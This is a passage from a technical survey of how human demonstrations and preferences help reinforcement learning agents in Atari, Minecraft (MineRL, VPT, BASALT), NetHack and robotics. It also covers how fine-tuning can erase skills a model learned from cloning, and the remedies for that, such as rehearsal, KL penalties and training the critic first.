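The agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained without demonstrations explored by occasionally taking a random action. The probability of a random action fell from 10% to 1% over the first 100,000 steps and stayed at 1% for the rest of the 50 million. No agent received an intrinsic reward for reaching new places. The experiment therefore shows that demonstrations beat this kind of random exploration in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. It leaves open whether the demonstrations have to come from people, and whether preferences alone would work with better exploration.

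A novelty reward might have brought the agent to the key, and the annotator could then have preferred clips of that. Song and colleagues used one such reward, RND, to train their expert to a score of about 6,400 in Montezuma's Revenge. Researchers normally combine RND with the game's score, though, so we can't infer from that result how well it would have worked with a few thousand comparisons instead of the score. The choice of novelty reward would also have mattered. *RLeXplore* (2024) tested eight intrinsic rewards with PPO on this game for 100 million steps, and only RND produced significant results.

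For agents that can see the score, Hester and colleagues compared demonstrations with a novelty reward, using published results for DQN with a bonus for rarely visited states. DQfD did better in four of the six hard exploration games for which both had scores. In Private Eye, it scored 40,908 and DQN with the bonus scored 15,807. Its lead was only 28% in Montezuma's Revenge, where it scored 4,740 and DQN with the bonus scored 3,706. PDD DQN, which used neither demonstrations nor the bonus, scored 0.1 there. Go-Explore later scored much higher on the game without human demonstrations, and Uber's *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* reports that it beat the best imitation-based agents.

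## What did demonstrations add in Minecraft?

Montezuma's Revenge always starts in the same chamber, so an agent can score well by learning one route. Minecraft generates a new world for each episode, so a route to a diamond in one world is useless in the next. Demonstrations still helped a lot. An agent first trained to imitate human play learned to mine diamonds about as often as people do, on a task where training from random weights earned almost no reward. Besides the demonstrations, this agent had rewards for obtaining the items that lead to a diamond. On Minecraft tasks with no reward function, the few teams that tried adding preference learning to imitation got no visible benefit.

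### Eleven items before a diamond

A new player has no tools. Hitting a tree yields logs, which the player turns into planks, and the planks into sticks and a crafting table. The player uses the table to make a wooden pickaxe, which can mine stone. The stone is used to make a furnace and a stone pickaxe, which can mine iron ore. The furnace smelts the ore into ingots for an iron pickaxe, which can mine diamonds. Guss, Castro and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL 2020 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors*, consider it practically impossible to get a diamond by naive random exploration. Even a player with an iron pickaxe has to search for diamonds, because they are rare. Iron is 20 times as common.

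Many of these steps need to happen only once per episode. To craft a wooden pickaxe, the player has to make a crafting table, place it, face it and then choose the crafting action. *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022) identifies this rarity as a main reason why agents failed. It is a problem for cloning too. Suppose a 15-minute recording has 18,000 steps, and the player crafts a pickaxe on one of them. A clone that gives this action a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.9 adds $\log 900 \approx 6.8$ to its loss on that step, but only 0.0004 to its average loss per step. Training therefore does little to correct the error, even though the error stops the clone from progressing.

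Guss and colleagues also tested simple methods on three easier tasks. In the first, the agent starts in a forest with an iron axe and earns a point for each log, up to 64. In the other two, it has a compass and must reach a place 64 metres away. It earns 100 points for arriving, and in one of them it also earns points for getting closer. The table gives each method's best average score over 100 consecutive episodes.

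| Method | Chopping trees | Navigation, reward at the goal only | Navigation, reward for getting closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 3.8 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| DQN | 3.7 | 0.0 | 55.6 |
| DQN pre-trained on recordings, no imitation loss | 4.2 | 6.0 | 95.0 |
| Behavioural cloning | 43.9 | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| Median human player | 64 | 100 | 164 |

Cloning collected almost 12 times as many logs as DQN, though its results varied widely between episodes. When the reward guided the agent towards the goal, DQN scored ten times as much as cloning. The pre-trained DQN learned values from the recordings and kept the recordings in its replay buffer, but it barely beat random play at collecting logs. Agents without an imitation loss had also done poorly in Hester and colleagues' Atari experiments.

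### Three competitions with a limit on practice

The MineRL Diamond competitions of 2019, 2020 and 2021 asked teams to train an agent that finds a diamond within 15 minutes of game time. The organisers rewarded each item on the way once per episode:

| Points | Items |
|---|---|
| 1 | Log |
| 2 | Planks |
| 4 each | Stick, crafting table |
| 8 | Wooden pickaxe |
| 16 | Stone |
| 32 each | Stone pickaxe, furnace |
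| 64 | Iron ore |
| 128 | Iron ingot |
| 256 | Iron pickaxe |
| 1,024 | Diamond |

An agent that gets everything except the diamond scores 547.

In the main competition, an agent could take only eight million steps during training, or about 444 full episodes. Teams also had 60 million recorded steps of human play on seven Minecraft tasks, roughly 830 hours, which was over seven times as many steps as their agents could take. The organisers wanted to encourage methods that learn from people, so the competition shows how useful demonstrations are when practice is scarce. To keep teams from submitting networks they had already trained, the organisers retrained the finalists' agents from random weights, with different textures in the game.

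No team found a diamond under these rules. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2020), in *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, report that the 2019 winner got as far as an iron pickaxe in its best episode. The scores below are averages over 100 or 200 episodes in the final rounds.

| Year | Team | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | CDS | Q-learning for separate sub-tasks, with demonstrations in their own replay buffer | 61.61 |
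| 2019 | mc_rl | Imitation only, for separate sub-tasks | 42.41 |
| 2019 | i4DS | Cloning, then reinforcement learning | 40.80 |
| 2019 | karolisram | PPO without demonstrations | 7.87 |
| 2020 | HelloWorld | One policy per stage, using imitation and reinforcement learning | 39.55 |
| 2020 | michal_opanowicz | Cloning only | 13.29 |
| 2021 | X3 | Reinforcement learning for separate sub-tasks, with cloning | 76.97 |
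| 2021 | WinOrGoHome | Cloning only | 22.97 |

The team that originally won in 2020 had scored 72.51, but the organisers later disqualified it for breaking the rules.

Seven of the top nine teams in 2019 used the recordings, and the best of them scored nearly eight times as much as karolisram's PPO agent. The value of adding reinforcement learning is less clear. In 2019, mc_rl, which didn't practice in the game at all, did slightly better than i4DS, which used cloning followed by reinforcement learning. In 2020 and 2021, the best entries that combined the two methods scored about three times as much as the best that used only cloning. The teams used different networks and divided the task differently, so the scores don't isolate the effect of practice. The scores are also noisy, because a single episode that reaches an iron pickaxe adds more than five points to an average over 100 episodes.

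The baselines that the company Preferred Networks built for the 2020 competition allow a closer comparison. *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions* (Guss, Milani and colleagues, 2021) reports that DQfD scored 2.39 and PDD DQN scored 0.11. These are the same two algorithms that Hester and colleagues compared on Atari. Soft Q imitation learning (SQIL), which also learns from demonstrations and rewards the agent for reproducing recorded steps, scored 2.94. Rainbow, a stronger version of DQN without demonstrations, scored 0.42. A log and planks together are worth 3 points, so demonstrations got these standard algorithms only about as far as the second item.

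### Dividing the task and choosing the actions

The leading teams did better partly by dividing the task. HelloWorld split each episode into stages according to the reward collected so far and trained a separate policy for each, so the furnace stage didn't have to share a network with tree-chopping, which fills far more of the recordings. X3 trained a high-level policy to choose among policies for sub-tasks, and its agent also learned to imitate its own successful attempts.

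Teams also used the recordings to simplify the controls. In 2020 the organisers disguised each action as a list of 64 numbers to prevent teams from programming agents by hand. Many teams then grouped similar recorded actions into clusters and let the agent choose a cluster. This narrowed the agent's choices to the kinds of actions people use, even before any imitation. michal_opanowicz used 120 clusters and another team, NoActionWasted, used 150. NoActionWasted found that with fewer clusters, some rare but important actions disappeared.

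WinOrGoHome built on NoActionWasted's design in 2021. In the cloning loss, it gave more weight to steps where the inventory or the held item changed, which partly makes up for how rarely crafting occurs. With this and several other changes, the score rose from 12.79 to 22.97.

### Diamonds without the limit

In 2021 the organisers added an introductory track without the limits on practice and programming. WinOrGoHome's entry in that track found 21 diamonds in 100 episodes and scored 645.55. The team trained it with PPO on 2.5 billion frames, about 300 times the main competition's limit. They also designed 20 useful actions by hand, blocked some of them when they made no sense, and wrote a more detailed reward.

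The competition's first diamonds came from reinforcement learning, with human knowledge built into the actions and the reward. X3's entry in this track relied even more on programming. A hand-written program controlled every stage except tree-chopping, which the agent learned with SQIL. The entry got an iron pickaxe in 70% of runs and a diamond in 10%. Kanervisto and colleagues point out that crafting takes a single if-then rule, whereas finding a tree and walking up to it is hard to program. The two tracks differ in so many ways that we can't tell how much of the improvement came from extra practice and how much from hand-written knowledge.

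### Labelling 70,000 hours of video

The internet has far more Minecraft play than the competition's 830 hours, but a video shows only the screen. Cloning also needs the player's key presses and mouse movements. In *Video PreTraining* (VPT), Baker and colleagues recovered them with an *inverse dynamics model*, a network that infers the action at each moment from the frames before and after it:

$$p_{\mathrm{IDM}}(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_T) \qquad\text{compared with}\qquad \pi(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_t)$$

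A policy, on the right, gets only the frames up to time $t$. If a player is standing between a tree and a cave, the policy has to predict which one the player will go to. The inverse dynamics model also gets the next frames. If the view swings left in those frames, the player must have moved the mouse left. This model has to learn how the controls affect the screen, which is simpler than learning what people will decide to do.

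Baker and colleagues paid contractors $20 an hour to play while a program recorded their actions, and trained the inverse dynamics model on 1,962 hours of this play. On new recordings, the model predicted 90.6% of key presses correctly and explained 97% of the variance in mouse movements. It needed roughly a hundredth of the data that a clone would need for similar accuracy. Fewer hours may have been enough. When they trained clones on labels from weaker inverse dynamics models, the clones' crafting improved little once the labeling model had been trained on 100 hours of play, which would cost about $2,000.

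The researchers then searched the web for Minecraft videos and found about 270,000 hours. A classifier removed segments with channel logos, a picture of the player's face or the wrong game mode, which left about 70,000 hours, or eight years of continuous play. The inverse dynamics model labelled this footage, and a policy with half a billion weights learned to imitate it. Training the policy took nine days on 720 graphics processors.

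One problem was idle time in the demonstrations. Human players were idle on 35% of steps, but early clones were often idle on more than 95%. Baker and colleagues removed idle steps from the training data, and the clones crafted more.

### What the clones could do

Baker and colleagues let the finished clone play for 60 minutes at a time. It chopped trees, made planks, swam, hunted animals and explored villages. It also made crafting tables, but only 0.19 per hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. It got no further towards a diamond.

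Further cloning on narrower datasets improved these results. One dataset contained about 3,000 hours from the opening minutes of videos whose titles or descriptions suggested a new game. After training on it, the clone made 2.5 times as many crafting tables and collected 4.3 times as many logs as the original, but showed no new skills. The other dataset contained about 420 hours of contractors building a simple house. The clone trained on this data made 213 times as many crafting tables as the original and also learned to make wooden and stone tools.

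The amount of video mattered as well. Clones trained on up to 5,000 hours made no crafting tables without further training. After further training on house-building, only the clone trained on all 70,000 hours made stone tools. That clone also had a much larger network than the others, so the extra video may not explain the whole improvement.

### Three starts for the diamond pickaxe

For reinforcement learning, Baker and colleagues set a harder goal than the competition did. The agent had ten minutes to make a diamond pickaxe, which takes three diamonds and two sticks. The controls were also harder, because the agent had to open menus and drag items with a mouse, as a person does, while crafting in the competition was a single action.

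The agent earned rewards for the items along the way, up to a limit for each:

| Items | Reward for the full rewarded quantity of each |
|---|---|
| Logs, planks, sticks, crafting table, wooden pickaxe, stone, stone pickaxe, furnace | 1 |
| Coal, torches | 2 |
| Iron ore, iron ingots, iron pickaxe | 4 |
| Three diamonds | 8 |
| Diamond pickaxe | 8 |

For example, the agent earned a reward of 1/8 for each of the first eight logs and 4/3 for each of the first three pieces of iron ore. Rewards for diamonds and diamond pickaxes had no limit, to encourage the agent to continue after the first ones.

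Each training run started from one of three policies and used a smaller network with about 248 million weights. A run lasted about 1.4 million episodes and 16.8 billion frames, which is about 27 years of play and 2,100 times the competition's limit.

| Start | Results after reinforcement learning | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Occasional sticks from breaking leaves, no reliable log collection | Almost 0 |
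| Clone of all the videos | Everything up to iron ore and furnaces, but no iron ingots | About 13 |
| The same clone, further trained on early-game videos | Iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, diamonds in almost 20%, diamond pickaxe in 2.5% | 25 |

Baker and colleagues suggest that the second agent got stuck because its starting policy almost never smelted iron, even when it had the materials. The videos it learned from did show people using furnaces.

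The third agent's extra videos came from the original 70,000 hours, so they contained no new behaviour. They gave more weight to the opening of the game, and this was enough for the agent to learn to make a diamond pickaxe instead of stopping at iron ore.

A higher initial score did not guarantee a better final result. In a preliminary experiment, Baker and colleagues also started reinforcement learning from the clone trained on house-building. It learned faster at first, as we would expect from its tool-making, but the early-game clone overtook it after 800,000 episodes and showed signs of smelting iron. The contractors had built their houses mainly from wood, sand and dirt, so training on their play may have made smelting even less likely. The preliminary runs used a different reward and a stronger KL penalty than the main ones.

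### How much credit the demonstrations deserve

The item rewards were essential too. Before reinforcement learning, the early-game clone could make or collect only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. If only the diamond pickaxe had earned a reward, almost every episode would have scored zero. Cloning made the first rewards reachable, and each reward helped the agent reach the next. The gaps between rewards could still be long, since people often take more than 10,000 actions to find a diamond after making an iron pickaxe.

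The rewards could also mislead the agent. Once it has made a wooden pickaxe, the quickest way to get stone is to dig straight down. But this leaves the crafting table on the surface, and the agent needs it to make a stone pickaxe. A better plan is to pick up the table first, even though this earns no immediate reward.

The runs differed in more than their starting weights. The agents started from clones had a KL penalty that kept them close to the clone, while the agent started from random weights had a bonus for varied actions. Without the penalty, an agent started from the early-game clone stalled at its first four items. The comparison therefore shows the value of starting from a clone and staying close to it during training, and a warm start alone would have achieved much less.

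Each result comes from one training run. The difference between almost no reward and 25 is too large for having only one run to matter much, but the 2.5% might change in a second run. The agent that started from random weights had no novelty reward, so the experiment doesn't show what better exploration could do. Dreamer, a later agent, collected diamonds without any demonstrations.

The comparison with people needs some care as well.

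| Item | Agent | Human players |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | Over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | Almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

The agent found diamonds slightly more often than people did but made the diamond pickaxe only about a fifth as often. About 80% of the people who found a diamond went on to make the pickaxe, while the agent did so in about 13% of the attempts where it found one. The human percentages appear to cover the first ten minutes of attempts that had a 20-minute limit. If so, the players had less reason to hurry than the agent, and the comparison favors the agent.

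### Tasks without a reward function

A program can check the inventory for a diamond, but a reward for a beautiful waterfall is much harder to program. The BASALT competitions (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost Lifelike Tasks) used four tasks with hard-to-program rewards: find a cave, make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, build an animal pen in a village, and build a house that matches the village's style. Teams received a written description of each task and human demonstrations, but no reward function.

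To score the agents, people watched pairs of videos and chose the agent that had done the task better. TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo, turned these choices into a rating $x$ for each agent on each task. The organisers then normalised the ratings,

$$\hat x = \frac{x-\mu}{\max(\sigma,1)}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the ratings for that task, and averaged over the four tasks. An average agent scores about zero. The scores depend on which other agents took part, so we can't compare them between years.

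Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the first competition. The team in third place, NotYourRL, tried the method of Ibarz and colleagues, which combines DQfD with a reward model trained on comparisons. They ran out of time to collect human judgements, so they generated the labels with three rules:

- A clip of a human demonstration beats a clip of the agent.
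- A clip of the agent beats a clip of random play.
- A clip from later in an episode beats an earlier one.

The reward model predicted these labels with over 80% accuracy on all four tasks. But when the team trained the agent on the predicted reward, they saw no improvement in its behaviour. They submitted the policy they had trained by imitation alone, which averaged 0.55, compared with −0.21 for the organisers' clone.

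A model can reach high accuracy here without knowing anything about the task. Suppose each rule supplies a third of the pairs. A model that recognises only whether a person, the agent or a random policy is playing would get the first two kinds of pair right and half of the third kind, for an accuracy of 83%. It could do this from the smoothness of the camera movement, without learning what a cave looks like. Shah and colleagues similarly suspect that the examples were easy to tell apart but contained too little information about the task.

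The experiment is therefore evidence about these automatic labels, but very weak evidence about human preferences. None of the top teams that year collected human feedback during training. The winner, KAIROS, combined a navigation policy learned by imitation with hand-written rules and a classifier trained on about 82,000 labelled images. The second-place team, obsidian, used only imitation, with a method that learns values from demonstrations. The top three teams had average scores between 0.55 and 0.67, and Shah and colleagues think a second round of judging might have ranked them differently.

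### Two unfinished attempts to add preferences

In 2022 the organisers asked teams to build on the VPT models and supplied over 600 hours of demonstrations of the four tasks. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes two entries based on preference comparisons. KAIROS proposed a method that learns from demonstrations and from human comparisons of videos of the agent at the same time. KABasalt aimed to train a policy by imitation, then improve it with a reward model learned from preferences. Both teams won research prizes, which the judges awarded for ideas even when scores were low.

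| Entry | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human player | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| First human player | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (winner) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| Organisers' cloned baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.41 | −0.31 | −0.38 |
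| Random actions | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

The text of the paper gives GoUp an overall score of 2.09, which doesn't match its scores on the four tasks.

Both preference-based entries and the organisers' baseline, a VPT model further trained by behavioural cloning on the demonstrations, scored about one point above random play. The two entries averaged 0.04 and 0.06 points below the baseline, which is probably too little to distinguish them from it. Judges called 28% to 44% of the comparisons a draw, depending on the task.

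GoUp owed much of its success to programming. The team used a VPT model to move around, trained detectors to recognise caves, animals and flat ground, and wrote scripts for much of the rest, including building the house's pillars, walls and doors. GoUp still finished well below both human players. The second- and third-place teams relied on demonstrations. UniTeam searched the recordings for the situation most similar to the current one and copied the player's actions, and voggite improved the cloned baseline by giving rare actions more weight.

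The scores of KAIROS and KABasalt are weak evidence about preference learning. KABasalt's team put much of its effort into making the VPT models work with existing software for imitation and reinforcement learning, and was still developing its method afterwards. A low score could come from the method, a programming error, poor settings or too little training. To measure what preferences contributed, we would need to compare each entry with the same entry without preferences.

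Computing power and human feedback were also limited. The organisers retrained the finalists for up to four days on one old graphics processor, with at most ten hours of human feedback across all four tasks. Reinforcement learning in the VPT study took six days on 80 graphics processors for one task. At the rate of 750 comparisons per hour that Ibarz and colleagues assumed, ten hours would provide about 1,900 comparisons per task, compared with 6,800 for each Atari game. The real number would probably be lower, because judging an attempt to build a house takes longer than judging a two-second clip.

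Two such entries are only weak evidence against preferences, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose preferences help, but only one team in five gets the method fully working before the deadline. The chance that two teams both fail to show a benefit is then $0.8^2$, or 64%. If preferences don't help, both teams would almost always fail to show one. The two results therefore lower the odds that preferences help by a factor of only about 1.6.

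## Why can reinforcement learning erase what the demonstrations taught?

A cloned policy can lose skills during reinforcement learning before it gets to use them. Early in training, the agent mostly practises the start of the task, and the changes that improve its performance there also alter weights it needs for later parts. This is *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of earlier skills when a network trains further on data that does not involve them. Cloning also leaves the value function untrained, so its first estimates can push a good policy towards worse actions.

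### Learning to open the drawer

Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, divide a task's states into those close to the start and those far from it, which the agent reaches only after getting through the close ones. In one of their examples, a robot arm has to open a drawer, then pick up an object and place it. The pre-trained policy could move objects but not open drawers. During fine-tuning, it forgot how to move objects before it learned to open the drawer, and then struggled to relearn how to move them.

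A policy with only three weights shows how this can happen. Suppose the arm can only pull or push. Pulling opens the drawer, which earns a reward, and 20 pushes in a row then put the object in place. The policy's log-odds are

$$\log\frac{P(\text{pull})}{P(\text{push})} = w + a \;\;\text{(drawer closed)}, \qquad \log\frac{P(\text{push})}{P(\text{pull})} = b - w \;\;\text{(drawer open)}$$

The weight $w$ applies in both situations, while $a$ applies only when the drawer is closed and $b$ only when it is open. At the start, $w = 0$, $a = -3$ and $b = 3$, so the policy pushes 95% of the time in either situation. With the drawer open, it completes 20 pushes in a row in about 38% of attempts.

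Learning to pull raises $w$ and $a$ by equal amounts, because they have the same effect on the log-odds. By the time the policy pulls at a closed drawer 95% of the time, $w = 3$ and $a = 0$. Now $b - w = 0$, so with the drawer open the policy pushes only half the time. It completes the 20 pushes needed for the last reward about once in a million attempts, as rarely as a random policy would. Practice with an open drawer would have raised $b$ to compensate, but the agent had hardly any.

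Unlike the drawer policy, a clone of complete recordings usually has some skill at every stage, but it can still get stuck near the start. If, because of small errors, it passes the first stage in only 5% of attempts, a batch of 100 episodes has 100 examples of the first stage and about five of the next. Wołczyk and colleagues call this the *imperfect cloning gap*, and they call the drawer case, in which the policy lacks the early skill altogether, a *state coverage gap*.

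### NetHack and Montezuma's Revenge

In NetHack, the player explores, fights and finds food in a dungeon that changes with every game. Wołczyk and colleagues started from a clone that other researchers had trained on 115 billion steps of play by AutoAscend, a hand-written bot. The clone scored a little over 5,000 points but rarely left the first level of the dungeon. When they fine-tuned it with a version of PPO, its score fell and did not recover. When they added a penalty for moving away from the clone, the score rose to over 10,000, twice the previous best for a neural network playing the same character.

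A lower score could mean that the agent forgot its later skills or that it played the opening worse, so Wołczyk and colleagues tested the later skills directly. They saved games when AutoAscend first entered level 4 or Sokoban, a side branch with a box-pushing puzzle. At intervals during fine-tuning, they had the agent play on from these saved games and averaged its return over 200 episodes. Agents with the penalty did consistently better on level 4 than the agent without it.

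The agent without the penalty lost its skill at Sokoban, and lack of practice may not be the only reason. The puzzle gives no immediate reward, so training also favours doing something else, even though finishing it unlocks equipment the agent needs for a high score later.

In one experiment on Montezuma's Revenge, a policy was trained only on the part of the game from Room 7 onward, then fine-tuned on the whole game using PPO with RND's novelty reward. While it was learning the earlier rooms, its success rate in Room 7 dropped considerably. Once it started reaching Room 7, after about 20 million steps, its success rate there began to improve but did not return to the original level. Another agent, which rehearsed the old behaviour during fine-tuning, kept its success rate stable, and its score rose above the first agent's at around the time it reached Room 7.

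This timing is good evidence for forgetting, because the benefit of rehearsal appeared when the old skill became useful. But the starting policy had learned from part of the game rather than from demonstrations, and the researchers had deliberately left it without the early skills. Of their three main experiments, only the one in NetHack started with a policy trained to imitate demonstrations, and those came from a program rather than a human.

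In the third experiment, a simulated robot arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, remove a bolt and push an object around a wall. Its starting policy could do only the last two. Ordinary fine-tuning was no better than training from random weights, but with rehearsal the policy completed all four stages in 80% of attempts.

Wołczyk and colleagues also measured how likely the fine-tuned policy was to choose the original policy's actions. After 100,000 steps, it still gave a high probability to some of the right actions for pushing an object around a wall, but its success rate had fallen to zero. After 500,000 steps, the probabilities were low everywhere. When the agent later relearned the stage, the probabilities did not return to their original values, which suggests that the agent had found a new solution instead of recovering the old one.

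### Which states to rehearse

Wołczyk and colleagues compared several remedies. *Elastic weight consolidation* (EWC) penalises changes to the weights themselves:

$$L_{\mathrm{EWC}} = \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i^* - \theta_i)^2$$

Here $\theta_i^*$ is the original value of weight $i$, and $F_i$ estimates how strongly the policy's action probabilities depend on it. Two other remedies penalise changes in behaviour. They use the same divergence from the original policy $\pi_*$ but average it over different states:

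$$L_{\mathrm{rehearsal}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim B}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_*(s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(s))\big], \qquad L_{\mathrm{kickstarting}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim \pi_\theta}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_*(s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(s))\big]$$

Rehearsal uses a stored set $B$ of states from the original training, while *kickstarting* uses the states the agent is visiting now. Another method tried on the robot keeps old steps in the replay buffer, so it works only with algorithms that learn from such a buffer.

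| Method | NetHack | Montezuma's Revenge | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Score fell | Behind rehearsal | No better than random weights |
| EWC | Declined after some training | Fast start, then levelled off | Some improvement |
| Rehearsal | Second best | Best | Best |
| Kickstarting | Best, over 10,000 | Failed | Failed |
| Old steps in the replay buffer | Not tested | Not tested | Second best |

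Kickstarting failed in two of the tasks because the original policy had learned nothing about their opening states. In the drawer example, kickstarting would keep pulling the policy back towards pushing at a closed drawer. It worked in NetHack, where the clone already played the opening reasonably well. Even there, it was poor at preserving the Sokoban skill, because an agent that hasn't reached Sokoban isn't penalised for forgetting it. Rehearsal preserved that skill because AutoAscend's recordings included the puzzle.

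For a policy cloned from complete human recordings, either remedy could work, and Wołczyk and colleagues recommend testing both when in doubt. They also warn that any such method can hold the agent back if the original policy was poor. This happened in the Atari game Enduro, where continuing to imitate a weak player lowered the score.

### How strong should the penalty be?

Baker and colleagues used a KL penalty of this kind in Minecraft. As a single objective, training maximises

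$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \;-\; \rho\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{BC}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big]$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{BC}}$ is a frozen copy of the clone and the coefficient $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty. The clone comes first in the divergence, which makes it expensive to drop something the clone does. Suppose the clone uses a furnace with probability 1% in some state. If fine-tuning lowers this to 0.01%, the divergence is 0.036, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. With the two policies in the opposite order, as in *Demonstration-Regularized RL*, dropping the furnace completely would give a divergence of only 0.010.

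To see what $\rho$ does, take one state with two actions, where the better action earns 1 point more but the clone chooses it only 1% of the time. Maximising the objective gives these probabilities:

| Coefficient $\rho$ | Probability of the better action |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.027 | 97% |

If the penalty's coefficient is too large, the agent barely improves on the clone, and if it is too small, the penalty does little to stop early updates from erasing skills. Baker and colleagues ran into both problems. They settled on a coefficient that starts at 0.2 and is multiplied by 0.9995 after each iteration, so it falls to about 0.027 after 4,000 iterations. The penalty was therefore strongest while the agent was learning the early items and weakened as later skills came into use.

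They also fine-tuned their early-game clone without the penalty. Its reward stopped rising after about 100,000 of the 1.4 million episodes in a full run. It never obtained anything beyond crafting tables and the other early items the clone could already get, whereas with the penalty the same clone learned to make diamond pickaxes.

The run without the penalty also used a lower learning rate, the best of five that Baker and colleagues tried. At the standard rate, the agent did not even learn to collect logs, so the stall was probably not caused by carelessly chosen settings. But they inferred the forgetting from the stall and did not test the later skills separately, the way Wołczyk and colleagues did in Room 7.

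Baker and colleagues suspect that the penalty also prevented overly large changes while the value function was still inaccurate. It replaced the usual bonus for varied actions, which pushes the agent towards random play when it has not yet learned which action is better. In that situation, the penalty instead pushes the agent towards playing like a person.

Baker and colleagues credit the penalty to earlier work on AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019) describes how AlphaStar first learned a diverse set of strategies by predicting actions in recordings of human games. Reinforcement learning then maximised its win rate against a mixture of opponents. DeepMind (2019) reports that the league of competing agents started only from agents trained on human play, and that AlphaStar ranked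 above 99.8% of active players. Human data shaped both the starting policy and, through the penalty, later training. The ranking doesn't show how much the penalty added, because it also reflects the league and the rest of the system.

### A good policy with an untrained value function

Many algorithms train a policy, called the *actor*, together with a value function, called the *critic*. The critic helps judge each action. A simple estimate of how much better an action was than expected is

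$$\hat A = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

where $V(s)$ is the critic's value for the current state and $V(s')$ its value for the next one. A positive $\hat A$ makes the action more likely.

Suppose a robot is looking for an oven and stands in a doorway between the kitchen and the hall. An untrained critic might output 0.5 for the doorway, 0.2 for the kitchen and 0.7 for the hall. With no immediate reward and $\gamma = 0.99$, the estimated advantage of entering the kitchen is $0.99 \times 0.2 - 0.5 \approx -0.30$, and that of entering the hall is about $+0.19$. The update makes the robot less likely to enter the kitchen, even if the clone was right to go there.

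In *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*, Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2022) isolated this problem by training an actor and critic to a medium level, then replacing the critic with a randomly initialized one and continuing training. Performance decayed as the actor forgot its good initial policy. The environment stayed the same, so a change of task can't explain the decay.

Ramrakhya, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *PIRLNav* that training the critic on the demonstrations would make its estimates too optimistic, because the demonstrations contain only successes. They instead ran the cloned policy and trained the critic on the results before changing the policy.

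A virtual robot with a camera and a position sensor had to find an object, such as a bed, in an unfamiliar house. It had 500 steps to find it and received a reward only for success. The critic trained for eight million steps while the policy stayed frozen. Over the next four million, the policy's learning rate gradually rose from zero while the critic's fell. The full run lasted 300 million steps. The policy started as a clone of 20,000 human demonstrations, and the table shows success rates in new houses.

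| Training after cloning | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 52.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with an untrained critic | 53.6% |
| Critic trained first | 56.7% |
| Critic trained first, with gradual changes to both learning rates | 61.9% |
| KL penalty and a critic starting at zero, following Baker and colleagues | 59.7% |

In this task, performance with the untrained critic fell sharply at first, then recovered and ended slightly above the clone's. The early damage still prevented most of the possible improvement. Training the critic first took less than 3% of the steps and added 3.1 percentage points. The gradual changes in learning rates added another 5.2.

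The comparison with the KL penalty doesn't show how a longer-lasting penalty would have done, or whether combining one with a trained critic would be better still. Ramrakhya and colleagues multiplied the penalty's coefficient by 0.995 after each update, while Baker and colleagues used 0.9995. With 8,192 steps per update, the factor of 0.995 halved the coefficient about every 1.1 million steps, so the penalty had practically disappeared after the first 4% of training.

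A trained critic also doesn't prevent the forgetting in the drawer example, where the agent rarely practises the later stage. The clone in the house task already succeeded about half the time, so it kept visiting states from every part of the search. In NetHack or Minecraft, where a clone rarely gets far, it would make sense to both train the critic first and protect the later skills.

Khan and colleagues started PPO from a clone with an untrained critic and no penalty. In Lunar Lander, the agent was ahead of one that had started from random weights, fell behind it between 21,000 and 59,000 steps, then overtook it again. An inaccurate critic could explain why it fell behind, but they did not test this. In two mazes, the final policy scored below the model it had imitated, by 0.471 to 0.604 in the larger one. We can't attribute the whole gap to forgetting, since a clone can be worse than its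 teacher before reinforcement learning starts.

### Replaying the recordings

On Atari, DQfD kept imitating its demonstrations throughout training. A similar method for policy gradients, called DAPG, adds the demonstrations to every update:

$$g = \sum_{(s,a)\,\in\,\text{play}} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\hat A(s,a) \;+\; \lambda_0\lambda_1^k \hat A_{\max} \sum_{(s,a)\,\in\,\text{demos}} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

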